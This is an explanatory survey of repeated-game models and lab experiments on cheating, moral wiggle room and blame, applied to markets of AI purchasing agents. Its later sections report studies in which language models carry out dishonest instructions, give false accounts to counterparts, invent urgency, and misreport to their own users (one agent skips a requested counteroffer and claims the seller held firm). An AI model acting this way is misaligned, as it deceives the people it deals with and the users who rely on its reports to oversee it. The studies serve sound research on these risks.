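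*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyses the downside of strictness in a cartel, a group of firms that restrict output to keep prices high. The members need to trust one another much as a buyer and seller do, but each sees only the market price and its own output. A low price may mean that a rival has cheated by producing more, or that demand was weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed period and then resume restricting output.

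In equilibrium, the extra profit from producing slightly more exactly balances the greater risk of starting a price war, so no firm cheats. The firms can work this out, so they know that every low price comes from weak demand. They start price wars anyway, because a firm that expected the others to excuse a low price would begin to overproduce. Firms that haven't cheated therefore regularly suffer price wars whose only purpose is to deter cheating. The whole group suffers because the firms have no way to single out a suspect.

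Green and Porter add that firms setting the best possible rule would give up some profit in normal times to make price wars rarer or shorter. Similarly, a café chain could pay its wholesaler a little more, which would reduce the wholesaler's temptation to cheat and let the chain overlook more bad outcomes.

A middle course is to judge many orders together. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, considers an employer who sees a worker's results but not their effort. In a review strategy, the employer adds up the results over a block of periods and compares the total with what honest work should produce, less a margin for bad luck. A new review begins immediately if the worker passes, or after a period of low trust if they fail. Radner shows that if both are patient enough, they can get as close as they like to the efficient outcome.

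Reviews work because luck averages out over a block of orders. If the café chain fails any wholesaler with more than 15 bad outcomes in 100 orders, it will fail an honest one 4 per cent of the time and one that always cheats 87 per cent of the time. An honest wholesaler would almost certainly have at least one bad outcome in those 100 orders, which is enough to fail it under the one-strike rule. But a wholesaler that cheats on a quarter of its orders would fail a 100-order review only about 18 per cent of the time.

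A review also gives a seller that keeps count a new chance to cheat. A wholesaler with five bad outcomes in its first 80 orders can ship thin cups on all of the last 20 with less than a 0.1 per cent chance of failing the review. The chain could prevent this by keeping the tally secret. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, confirm that someone who sees performance privately and can commit to a rule in advance can enforce more than is possible when everyone sees the same signals. But they find that under certain conditions the gain is small, because the remaining inefficiency shrinks at the same rate in both cases as the players become more patient.

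### What a record has to contain

A buyer that meets a seller only once has no past orders of its own to review, so it has to rely on the seller's record with others. The usual model is a large population in which strangers meet in random pairs and play the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 + g and the cooperator loses l. So g is the extra gain from defecting against a partner who cooperates, and l is the loss a player avoids by defecting against a partner who defects.

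In *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020) give each player a record that counts their past defections. Noise adds to the count because the system sometimes records cooperation as defection. Two players cooperate if each has fewer than K defections on record. Otherwise both defect, and a player who reaches K stays in bad standing permanently.

The threshold K must be neither too low nor too high. With a 5 per cent error rate, a player who always tries to cooperate collects about five false defections in 100 meetings, so a threshold of three would eventually exclude nearly every long-lived player. But if K is 50, a player with a clean record can defect dozens of times before having to be careful. A workable threshold exists only if g is less than l/(1 + l). When lives are long and noise is small, the largest possible share of cooperators is then l/(1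 + l), or about 71 per cent with g at 0.5 and l at 2.5.

Cooperation depends on l because these records do not include the circumstances of a defection. A player who refuses to cooperate with a known cheat gets the same mark as one who cheats an honest partner. Since the later penalty is the same, only the immediate payoff can lead a player to cooperate with good partners and not with bad ones. A player must therefore gain more by defecting against a defector than against a cooperator. This is often plausible in trade, since shipping goods to a customer who never pays can be very costly. It does not hold in the "donation game" of many earlier studies, where helping reduces the helper's payoff by the same amount whoever receives the help, so the counting system fails there.

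A better record removes much of this difficulty. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, call a record first-order if it depends only on the player's own actions, and second-order if it also shows how partners acted towards that player. A second-order record can show that a wholesaler withheld a delivery because the customer had not paid. When players live long and there is very little noise, second-order records can support cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma of this kind, without information about the partners' own partners.

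First-order records can also sustain nearly full cooperation, but only for some payoffs. The gain from defecting must be larger against a defector than against a cooperator, and either this difference must be large or the gain from cheating must be small. In some cases, a few players must cooperate even with partners who are about to defect, since otherwise too many would end up in permanent bad standing. Clark and colleagues cite eBay as a platform where users cannot see how a trader's past partners behaved, and Airbnb as one where they can look up the feedback a user left for others.

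### When the record shows a failure but not who caused it

In many deals, even the parties do not know whose conduct caused a bad result. In *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024) model this with records that show only whether each past deal succeeded or failed. If both partners cooperate, the deal succeeds with probability p. If either defects, it fails. A failure on a player's record may therefore come from bad luck, the player's own defection or its partner's.

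The best strategy they find is tolerant. After a failure, a cooperator usually stays in good standing, but there is a small probability that everyone it meets later will regard it as a permanent defector. This probability can be very small if the future is valuable enough. When g is 0.2, p is 90 per cent and players expect 100 meetings on average, only about one failure in 420 has to end a player's good standing.

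Even this light punishment harms innocent players. A cooperator who meets a defector also defects, the deal fails, and the failure goes on both records. Bad standing can then spread from the players who had bad luck to those who happened to meet them. In a fixed pair, a failure harms only the two players themselves, and the best average payoff is

1 − g (1 − p) / p

The amount subtracted is the cost of deterrence from the cup game, in the special case where cheating always produces a bad outcome. Among strangers, the best average payoff is the square of the share of cooperators, μ, because a deal can succeed only when two cooperators meet:

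μ = (1 + g)/2 + √( ((1 + g)/2)² − g/p )

Fudenberg and Wolitzky also consider a simple form of partner choice, letting every player refuse a partner without adding a failure to either record. Cooperators then no longer lose their standing by meeting defectors, and the best average payoff among strangers rises to the square of the fixed pair's. The table gives the results for long-lived players when g is 0.2, where 1 means uninterrupted cooperation.

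| Chance that an honest deal succeeds | Fixed pair | Strangers who must deal | Strangers who may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 60% | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.64 |

When half of all honest deals fail, strangers cannot cooperate at all if they must deal with one another, but they still get most of the benefit if they may refuse. A greater temptation to cheat, g, has a similar effect to more noise. If one honest deal in nine fails, strangers who must deal cannot cooperate once g reaches 0.5. Fudenberg and Wolitzky infer that communities of strangers are best suited to small-stakes dealings, on the common assumption that the temptation to cheat grows in proportion to the stakes.

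These figures assume that two partners never pass up cooperation when it would be stable and better for both. Without that restriction, strangers can sometimes do as well as a fixed pair. A more serious limitation for subtle exploitation is that a deal in this model succeeds only if both partners behave well. Fudenberg and Wolitzky show that their strategy still works almost as well if a deal involving cheating has a small chance of succeeding. But a wholesaler that overcharges by 2 per cent delivers the cups nearly every time, so almost all its deals would be recorded as successes.

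### Records that a seller can edit

All these systems assume that the record is genuine. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2025) asks what happens when players can erase individual entries before meeting their next partner. The partner can't see the erased entries or how long the player has been in the game, so a seller with ten good reviews may have completed ten deals or a thousand.

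Such a seller has a reason to behave well at first, since it has to earn good reviews and cannot invent them, but this reason eventually disappears. Suppose the best possible record is worth $10,000 more in future profit than an empty one, and serving a customer honestly costs $200 more than cheating. The seller can always cheat, erase the review and keep its existing record, so the value of its record never falls. Honesty is worthwhile only if it raises that value by at least $200 on average, and the value can rise by no more than $10,000 in all. The seller therefore serves at most about 50 customers honestly, so over 5,000 deals it cheats in at least about 99 per cent of them.

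Pei proves that in any game where one action is always the most profitable in a single meeting, the share of deals in which players cooperate approaches zero as their expected lifespans grow, however patient they are. Players with very short lives do not cooperate either, because they have too few future deals to protect. Under some conditions, players with intermediate lifespans can sustain some cooperation.

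Adding false entries has a similar effect if the genuine ones are noisy. A player who can invent entries could create today any record it might have later, so the value of its position never rises over time. A bad entry must reduce that value to deter cheating, but honest players sometimes get bad entries too because of noise. The value of their position therefore declines until they have too little left to lose for bad entries to deter them from cheating. Without noise, a single genuine bad entry could prove that a player had cheated, and fear of one could keep everyone honest.

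When nobody can edit records, cooperation is easier if defecting is more rewarding against a defector than against a cooperator. If players can erase entries, the same payoff structure makes cooperation harder, and it rules cooperation out in equilibria that survive small private differences in payoffs. Marketplace rules designed for secure records could therefore fail once sellers learn to remove complaints.

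In an earlier version of the paper, Pei (2024) cites evidence that sellers in online markets have used bribes and harassment against customers who left negative reviews. He also shows that adding a small cost for erasing an entry does not restore cooperation. Erasing a whole record does less damage to cooperation, because the seller loses its good reviews along with the bad ones. Pei contrasts his result with earlier work in which players could erase only their whole record, and patient players could still cooperate.

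### What buyers must already know

In the reputation models, a café knows how often sturdy and thin cups lead to bad outcomes. A real buyer has to estimate both rates, and the innocent differences between wholesalers that make prices hard to compare also make these rates hard to estimate. If one seller's sturdy cups turn out badly as often as another's thin ones, the buyer can't tell from outcomes which kind a seller supplied, and the proof that a cheat's reputation must eventually disappear does not apply.

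The cafés must also correctly anticipate how a profit-seeking wholesaler would cheat. Equilibrium requires this by definition, but it is difficult in practice. Suppose a café considers only two possibilities, a wholesaler that never cheats and one that always does, while the real wholesaler ships thin cups in one order out of four. Bad outcomes then occur 12.5 per cent of the time, which is closer to the 10 per cent the café expects from an honest seller than to the 20 per cent it expects from a cheat, so its trust rises as evidence accumulates. With these numbers, any wholesaler that cheats on fewer than about 45 per cent of its orders becomes more trusted over time.

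Buyers may also disagree about what counts as a bad outcome. Clark and colleagues assume in their 2020 model that everyone assesses a given record the same way. They expect little to change if assessments differ, as long as each partner knows the other's assessment of them before acting, but they leave open the case where assessments are private. This could easily happen in a marketplace of AI agents, where one buyer's agent might treat a late delivery as bad luck and another might treat it as a reason to leave.

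## Laboratory experiments on how people assign blame when chance or a delegate intervenes

The models of repeated trade assume that sellers cheat whenever cheating is profitable and that buyers draw the correct conclusions from what they see. Economists and psychologists have tested both assumptions on people, usually students playing for small sums.

Many of these experiments use the dictator game, in which one participant, the dictator, divides a sum of money and another, the recipient, has to accept the division. A purely selfish dictator would keep everything, but typically 20 to 30 per cent give away exactly half. Dictators give less when a low payment could have another explanation.

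### Copying bad luck

In *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*, Andreoni and Bernheim (2009) paired 120 students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. One student in each pair, the dictator, divided $20 between the two, but sometimes chance set the split instead. Each dictator played with override probabilities of 0, 25, 50 and 75 per cent, and made a choice only after learning that chance had not intervened. In one group of 29 pairs, an override gave the recipient either $1 or $19, with equal probability. At the end, everyone in the room learned who the dictators were and how much each recipient got, but not whether the dictator or chance had set the amount.

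| Amount the dictator chose to give | Overrides impossible | Overrides 75% likely |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 17% | 10% |
| $1 | 3% | 48% |
| $10 | 69% | 34% |

The share of dictators who kept at least $19 thus rose from 20 to 58 per cent. In a second group of 30 pairs, where overrides gave the recipient $0 or $20, selfish choices clustered at $0 and nobody gave $1. Dictators copied whichever low amount chance might have imposed. As overrides became more likely, two in the first group switched from giving nothing to giving $1, which cost them a dollar but meant they could blame chance for the low amount.

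A recipient who got $1 when overrides were 75 per cent likely could not sensibly blame the dictator. Chance imposed $1 in 37.5 per cent of such games, and dictators chose it in about 12 per cent (48 per cent of the remaining quarter). Dictators were therefore responsible for only about 24 per cent of the $1 payments. But a recipient who never blamed the dictator would have excused almost half of the dictators whose decisions were not overridden.

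The earlier sample-size calculations assumed a fixed number of exploiters and estimated how well noise hides them, but in this experiment more noise also produced more exploiters. The calculations also assumed a small excess on every order, whereas a seller that behaves like these dictators would copy the shocks its customers already know. If paper prices jump by 5 per cent every few months, the cup wholesaler could add a 5 per cent rise of its own and pass it off as another jump.

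Andreoni and Bernheim explain the results by assuming that people differ in how much they care about fairness and that they also like others to think them fair. If x is the share given away, the dictator's satisfaction is

F(1 − x, m) + t G(x − ½)

The first part grows with the money kept, 1 − x, and with the dictator's image, m, or how fair others believe the dictator is. The second part is highest at an equal split, and its weight, t, is the dictator's true concern for fairness. Without overrides, someone who gives $9 out of $20 looks less fair than everyone who gives $10, so saving a dollar is rarely worth the damage to one's image. Consistent with this, earlier experiments often found few gifts just below half. With frequent overrides, a gift of $1 reveals little about t and damages the dictator's reputation much less.

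The dictators who avoided giving $9 faced recipients who knew the total and the fair share, whereas a café doesn't know the wholesaler's costs and usually doesn't know the competitive price, so a small shortfall doesn't stand out.

Giving the recipient a veto does not solve this. In the ultimatum game, the recipient can reject an offer and leave both players with nothing. If only the proposer knows the total, an offer of $5 could be half of $10 or a quarter of $20, so a recipient who rejects it may be refusing a fair split. Güth, Huck and Ockenfels studied a game of this kind in 1996, and Andreoni and Bernheim cite it among several ultimatum experiments as evidence that people act more selfishly when a selfish choice has an innocent explanation. A wholesaler that calls $49 its lowest possible price can hide a selfish choice in the same way, because the café can't see that the cups cost $40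 to supply.

### Choosing not to know

A dictator can also avoid finding out how a choice affects the recipient. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, offered dictators $6 for option A or $5 for option B. In the baseline, dictators could see that the recipient would get $1 under A and $5 under B, and most chose B. In another version, they saw only their own payoffs and did not know which option gave the recipient $5. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44 per cent chose without doing so.

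*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 45 per cent of participants (1,492 of 3,332) stayed ignorant across 14 later studies of this game. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues) combines 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in a wider set of variants. It reports that 40 per cent avoided the information and that being able to avoid it reduced altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points.

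Some of these people may not have been paying attention, but Grossman and Hua cite evidence that participants readily look when ignorance would no longer excuse a selfish choice, and that some stay ignorant even when it costs them money. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment on *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the original result in a double-blind experiment, designed so that experimenters couldn't link choices to individuals. Dana and colleagues had concluded that many people dislike seeing themselves as unfair, as well as being seen that way by others, which would explain why the effect persists when others can't tell who chose what.

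Ignorance also reduces the blame a dictator receives. In *Does willful ignorance deflect punishment?*, Bartling, Engl and Weber (2014) let a third party see the dictator's decision and its result, then punish the dictator. For the same unfair outcome, third parties punished dictators less if they had chosen not to look than if they had looked first.

The owner of the cup wholesaler can stay ignorant in the same way, by asking the agent for higher margins and never asking how it achieved them. If investigators judge owners only by what they knew, owners have a reason to avoid finding out. The punishers in the experiment knew that the dictator could have looked. To judge an owner similarly, an investigator would need to know which reports about the agent were available and which ones the owner opened.

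### Blame when someone else decides

When two people share a decision, each can use the other as an excuse. *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes a version of Dana and colleagues' experiment in which two dictators choose for one recipient, who receives the unfair amount only if both choose selfishly. Each dictator is much more likely to choose selfishly than when choosing alone. An unfair result doesn't identify one dictator as the person to blame, although either could have prevented it.

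*Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) describes an experiment in which a participant could choose a fair division, choose an unfair one or delegate the choice to someone else. Others could then punish them, and the experimenters used this punishment as a measure of blame. Delegating shifted the blame for the outcome, and the prospect of shifting it was a strong motive for delegating.

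People can punish a delegate for a decision the delegate didn't make. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting Blame?*, either the decision maker or a spokesperson told recipients how the money had been divided. When the spokesperson announced an unfair division, recipients punished both, although only the decision maker had chosen it. Punishing the spokesperson resembles a false positive, since the spokesperson only passed on the news.

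These results suggest a problem for partner choice among AI agents. Suppose the café chain blames an overcharge on the wholesaler's agent and refuses to deal with that agent again. The wholesaler can replace the agent, give the new one the same instructions, and keep the customer. To change the wholesaler's incentives, the chain has to hold the wholesaler responsible and take its orders elsewhere. People might blame the wholesaler more readily when its delegate is an AI agent than when it is a human, because software has no money to lose and did not volunteer for the job. Bartling and Fischbacher's participants delegated to other people, so their results do not show whether this is so.

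The best-known experiments on AI delegates study the principal rather than the victim. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people instruct machines to do tasks where cheating paid. Principals induced more cheating when they didn't have to ask for it explicitly and could instead choose the machine's training examples or give it a general goal. This was true whether delegation was optional or required.

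Köbis and colleagues also let principals write instructions in ordinary language for human agents and for large language models. The models were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions, although principals did not always ask them for more cheating. Explicit prohibitions tailored to the task reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

These experiments show that a principal who uses a machine can lose two safeguards against their own dishonesty: the discomfort of giving an explicit order and the chance that a human delegate will refuse. The experiments don't measure whom a victim would blame.

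### When silence should count as bad news

Selective disclosure would gain a seller nothing if buyers always reasoned correctly about what the seller left out. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Suppose a carton of cups is worth $54 to the café if the cups have thick walls, $48 if the walls are standard and $42 if they are thin. The three kinds are equally common. Every wholesaler knows which kind it sells and has a certificate that proves it. It can show the certificate for free or say nothing, but it can't forge one.

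If every wholesaler stayed silent, the café would pay the average value of $48. A wholesaler with thick cups would do better by showing its certificate and charging $54. A silent wholesaler would then have either standard or thin cups, which are worth $45 on average, so a wholesaler with standard cups would also show its certificate and charge $48. Only wholesalers with thin cups would have reason to stay silent. The café should work this out in advance and pay a silent wholesaler no more than $42.

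The argument can fail even if the café reasons perfectly. Suppose half of all wholesalers have no certificate, whatever kind of cups they sell, and the café can't tell which ones. Wholesalers that can prove their cups are thick or standard still do so. For each silent wholesaler hiding thin cups, three others are silent because they have no certificate. A carton from a silent wholesaler is then worth $46.50 on average, and a competitive café will pay that much. The wholesaler hiding thin cups gets $4.50 more than its carton is worth because the café can't distinguish its silence from a lack of paperwork.

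Even when no such excuse exists, people often fail to infer that withheld information is unfavourable. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple game in which a sender with private information could disclose it to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and on average their expectations were accurate. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of missing information.

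The receivers generally acted on their stated beliefs, so their main mistake was to expect too much from a silent sender. In the cup market, a café that paid a silent wholesaler the overall average of $48 would lose $6 on every carton of thin cups.

Repeated feedback helps buyers learn to distrust a silent seller only if they receive it and connect it with the seller's silence. If a wholesaler doesn't mention that its cups are thin, a café sees only that it uses slightly more of them, so it could keep buying for years without learning to distrust the wholesaler.

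A VoxEU column says policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". A buyer could also give its purchasing agent a list of facts that any seller can cheaply prove, and instruct it to assume the worst about any that a seller omits. This rule would catch missing information about wall thickness only if someone had put wall thickness on the list. It would also penalise honest sellers that lack a certificate, so the buyer would need to know how common such sellers are.

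### Punishing accidents and tolerating defections

People also make the opposite mistake and blame someone for bad luck. In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game*, Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009) asked one player to divide $10 by rolling one of three dice. One die usually gave a selfish division, another a fair one and the third a generous one, but any die could produce any of the three. The second player could infer the first player's intention from the choice of die, then respond. Punishment depended on the result as well as the intention, so a player who had chosen the fair die could still be punished for an unlucky roll.

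A later experiment, *To Punish or to Leave*, used two dice to compare punishment with partner choice. Some participants could reward the person who rolled or take money from them. Others decided whether to play the next round with the same person or a new one. The experimenters predicted that punishment would depend on both intention and outcome, but partner choice only on intention, because intentions predict a person's future behaviour better than accidents do.

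If that prediction is right, people choosing partners are less likely to hold bad luck against a partner when they can see which die that partner chose. The café, however, sees only the roll. Suppose a selfish die gives a selfish result four times in six and a fair die once in six, and partners choose each die equally often. After one selfish result, the chance that the partner chose the selfish die is 80 per cent. A participant who switched partners after every selfish result would therefore leave a partner who had chosen the fair die one time in five.

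Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied how people deal with such mistakes over many rounds. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which noise sometimes changed a player's intended move. They cooperated substantially more when the payoffs made lasting cooperation possible in equilibrium, and cooperative strategies then earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies were lenient, meaning they did not retaliate after a first defection, and many were also forgiving. FORRT, a project that tracks replications, records a successful one by Camerer and colleagues in 2016.

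Leniency involves the same trade-off as waiting for several bad outcomes before dropping a wholesaler. A player who retaliates only after two defections in a row will rarely punish an accident, but a partner who recognises the rule can exploit it by defecting every other round.

Participants in the experiment used many different strategies. Fudenberg and colleagues take this as a sign that participants had not fully learned how others played, whereas the equilibrium models assume that players have. When some buyers are lenient and others strict, no single rate of cheating is safe for a seller to use with all of them, but the seller can try to learn which buyers are lenient and overcharge only those.

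### From student games to markets of AI agents

The experimenters could measure blame cleanly because they removed most of what makes it hard to assign. They told participants the payoffs, and in the dice games they also revealed what the other player had tried to do. A recipient who got $1 out of $20 knew how much was missing and was unsure only about the cause, whereas the café may not know that it lost anything. People therefore made their mistakes in these games under much easier conditions than a buyer faces in a market.

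The exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to other settings, so they are a poor estimate of how many principals will avoid learning what their agents do. In the 14 studies that Grossman and Hua reviewed, the share of participants who stayed ignorant ranged from 16 to 73 per cent. In one experiment, the share fell sharply when the screen revealed the recipient's payoffs by default, and in another it fell when participants made the information choice and the payment choice on separate screens. Some studies, including ones with Norwegian participants, found no effect.

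Sellers' motives may differ even more from those of laboratory subjects. Andreoni and Bernheim's dictators cared what other people in the room thought of them, and Andreoni and Bernheim cite evidence that such concerns have little effect when the recipient is sufficiently removed from the dictator. A seller on the open internet may not care whether a stranger considers it fair, but it wants to keep its customers, so it can have a purely financial reason to make an overcharge look like bad luck. The laboratory results would then understate how often sellers do this.

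*When Does Moral Wiggle Room Arise?* (2026), a registered research plan, addresses a separate question, whether an AI agent itself takes more when it has an excuse. It proposes to run Dana and colleagues' game with both language models and people, using 40 to 80 model runs for each combination of persona and condition.

AI agents are easier to test than students in one respect. An auditor with access to the wholesaler's agent could give it the same cup order many times and change only whether the café has recently heard that paper prices are rising. If the agent's costs are the same in every run but it charges more when the café has heard the news, costs cannot explain the increase. The agent may be using the news as an excuse to charge more, or it may have learned that buyers who expect higher prices will pay them.

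## Experiments with AI agents that bargain

Researchers have run controlled comparisons of this kind with AI agents on both sides of the deal. They can replace one agent with another while keeping the goods and each side's limits the same, which lets them estimate the price a better agent would have gotten, a price that a café chain never sees.

### A market with stronger and weaker agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when the AI company let its Claude models trade its employees' belongings. Claude first interviewed 69 volunteers about what they wanted to sell and buy and how their agents should behave. Each agent then had $100 to spend and traded on the company's messaging service without consulting its owner again.

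Anthropic ran four copies of the market. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants later exchanged the goods from its 186 deals, which were worth just over $4,000. They learned which market was real and how the markets differed only after answering a survey.

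An Opus agent earned $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying it. Each difference was roughly 12 or 13 per cent of the mean price, which was about $20. The same buyer and seller traded a broken folding bicycle for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. The estimates may be somewhat too high, because the models were randomly assigned but the deals were not, and Opus may also have found better opportunities.

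The survey did not detect this disadvantage. Participants rated each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus agents' deals and 4.06 for Haiku agents'. If the ends of the scale stood for buyer and seller, a weak agent's bad purchases and bad sales would have pulled its average in opposite directions and cancelled out. Satisfaction ratings, which do not have this problem, were 0.22 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, a difference chance could easily produce.

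Twenty-eight people had a Haiku agent in one mixed market and an Opus agent in the other. When they ranked the bundles of goods their agents had traded, 17 preferred the Opus bundle and 11 the Haiku one. If people were equally likely to prefer either, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in three. The split would have had to be 20 to 8 or wider to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. But the group was too small to show that people noticed no difference. Even if 70 per cent of people preferred the stronger model's bundle, a sample of 28 would pass the threshold only about half the time.

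People understandably found the difference hard to see. In the real market, the average participant made five or six deals, mostly for second-hand things with no obvious market price. If people can judge the value of such things only to within about 50 per cent, they would need roughly 100 purchases to reliably detect a 12 per cent overpayment, according to the earlier sample-size formula.

The participants failed to notice that their own agents represented them poorly, which is different from failing to notice exploitation. Nobody accused a counterpart's agent of misconduct, and Anthropic measured prices and satisfaction rather than honesty. A café chain with a weak agent would need a better agent and would gain little by leaving its wholesaler, since the same agent would probably overpay the next one too.

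The owners' instructions had much less effect than the choice of model. Some owners asked their agents to be friendly, and others told them to bargain hard. Buyers who asked for hard bargaining did not pay less. Sellers who asked for it earned about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. An investigator could not have inferred from a high price that the owner had ordered aggressive tactics.

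### The cost of unequal agents

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured a similar gap in simulated sales of electronics, vehicles and real estate. They gave the buyer's agent the list price and a budget, and the seller's agent the list price and a wholesale cost estimated by GPT-4o. To calculate losses, they treated DeepSeek-R1 as a strong agent and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models as weak ones. They compared 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed.

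| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from list price | Change in the amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 6% | Baseline |
| Weak | Strong | 3–5% | About 1–2% more |
| Strong | Weak | 11–17% | 7–14% less |

Zhu and colleagues describe the last row as a fall in what the seller earns, but the percentages are changes in the sale price. Profit would fall by a larger percentage because the wholesale cost stays the same. If that cost is 80 per cent of the price, a 10 per cent price cut halves the profit. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so expensive properties dominate the percentages. These models are now old, but the Opus and Haiku results show that unequal bargaining persists in newer ones.

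A weak agent alone can thus cost a buyer about as much as the hidden 2 per cent take in the earlier cup example.

Other losses depended on the buyer's budget. Buyers' agents with large budgets tended to accept any offer they could afford, and the average discount varied by nearly nine percentage points between budget levels. In some negotiations, the seller's agent asked for the budget early and the buyer's agent revealed it. The seller's agent then quoted more than the list price, and the buyer's agent accepted without objecting. An investigator could tell from the price that the buyer overpaid, but would need the messages to see that the seller's agent had used the budget to set that price.

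### Misbehaviour that prices do not reveal

Unlike these two studies, *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents misled their counterparts, using 11,200 simulated negotiations. The experiment, PRESENT, tested whether an agent behaves differently when its user is available to give instructions and approve the deal. It covered eight models and seven games, such as selling a bicycle and dividing camping supplies. In each negotiation, the same model played both agents. In half of the runs, one agent had a user, whom GPT-5.6 Terra played, and in the rest that agent had only written instructions.

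Agents with a user earned 13.7 per cent more on average. They made 5.0 offers instead of 2.9 and generally conceded in smaller steps. The share that misbehaved towards the counterpart at least once also rose, from 2.6 to 5.5 per cent. The researchers counted three kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour towards the counterpart | Example | Without a user | With a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| False account of the negotiation | Saying an offer rose by $1,000 when it rose by $200 | 1.7% | 3.6% |
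| Unsupported urgency | Threatening to turn to other buyers when there are none | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Terms outside the negotiation | Cutting an hourly rate in return for future work that the game does not include | 0.7% | 1.1% |

The increase in the last row could be due to chance.

Agents misled their own users more often, in 14.3 per cent of negotiations. They misreported what had happened, claimed to have done things they hadn't, or invented a deadline. In one negotiation, an agent urged its user to accept a deal because the seller would not lower its price, although the seller had never said so. In another, the user asked for a counteroffer of $42. The agent accepted $43 without making the counteroffer, then reported that the other side had held firm. Such reports can lead a user to blame the wrong party. If the café chain judges its wholesaler from its own agent's summaries, it may stop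 buying from an honest seller.

The correlation between an agent's misbehaviour and its payout was practically zero in all six categories, three towards counterparts and three towards users. The largest positive value was 0.03. For very rare behaviour, a correlation this small could still hide a modest gain. If 0.9 per cent of agents invent urgency, for example, a correlation of 0.02 corresponds to a gain of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Even so, nobody could have used payouts to find the agents that misbehaved.

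Variations on the experiment separated the two effects further.

| The user's part in the negotiation | Change in payout | Agents that misbehaved towards the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Baseline | 2.6% |
| Present, but leaves every decision to the agent | −0.3% | 3.7% |
| Gives instructions only at the start | +7.0% | 4.1% |
| Takes part throughout | +13.7% | 5.5% |

A passive user increased misbehaviour without raising payouts at all. Someone who watched only the results would have concluded that nothing had changed.

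### How reliable the AI judge is

These rates depend on another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the negotiations and labelled the misbehaviour. To choose a judge, the team compared four models' labels with those one researcher had assigned by hand to 229 turns from 20 negotiations. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of a judge's flags that are correct with the share of real cases it finds, and is 1 for a perfect judge. Sol scored 0.90 on single turns and 0.84 on whole negotiations. No other candidate scored above 0.58, so a study with a different judge could have reported very different rates.

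This check is useful but small. With labels from only one person, we can't tell how often two careful readers would disagree. The team also chose the best of four judges using the same 20 negotiations from which it reports the score, which tends to inflate the score. At a rate of 5.5 per cent, 20 typical negotiations would include about one agent that misbehaved towards its counterpart, so the labels may contain few examples of the conduct that matters most here.

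Sol may also have flagged blameless agents. If it did so 2 per cent of the time, most of the 2.6 per cent found without a user would be mistakes. Such mistakes less easily explain why the rate doubled with a user, because a constant error rate would raise both figures by about the same amount. Negotiations with a user were longer, which gave Sol more messages to misread. But when Pan and colleagues controlled for length, the gap shrank only from 2.9 to 2.0 percentage points and remained statistically significant.

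The judge comes from the same developer as two of the eight tested models. One of those two, GPT-5.6 Terra, had the lowest rate of misbehaviour towards counterparts when a user was present. That model may have behaved better, but models from one developer tend to make similar errors, so it would be sensible to repeat the labelling with a judge from another developer.

### Whether the counterpart notices

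The judge in PRESENT could read an agent's private exchanges with its user, whereas a counterpart sees only the messages it receives. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) comes closer to measuring what a deceived agent notices. Its agents bargained over cheap groceries such as rice and soap. The buyer had a maximum price and the seller a minimum. In some runs, one agent knew both limits, while the other knew only the range in which its counterpart's limit lay.

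An AI judge that knew both limits then scored the informed agent's honesty and the uninformed agent's credulity from 0 to 4. Across five models, honesty averaged about 1.1, close to the score for claims that are misleading but technically true. In one case, a seller with a minimum of $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price". Credulity averaged about 2.5, halfway between the scores for weighing claims critically and for tending to trust them without pushing back.

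When neither agent knew the other's limit, average honesty was slightly higher, at about 1.4, but credulity fell to about 1.8. The agents were more trusting in the runs where their counterparts were less honest. One would expect the opposite if they could recognise deception, although the runs also differed in what each agent knew. Credulity is also an imperfect measure of detection. An agent that let a claim pass without believing it could look credulous, and an agent that doubted everything might still not know which claim was false.

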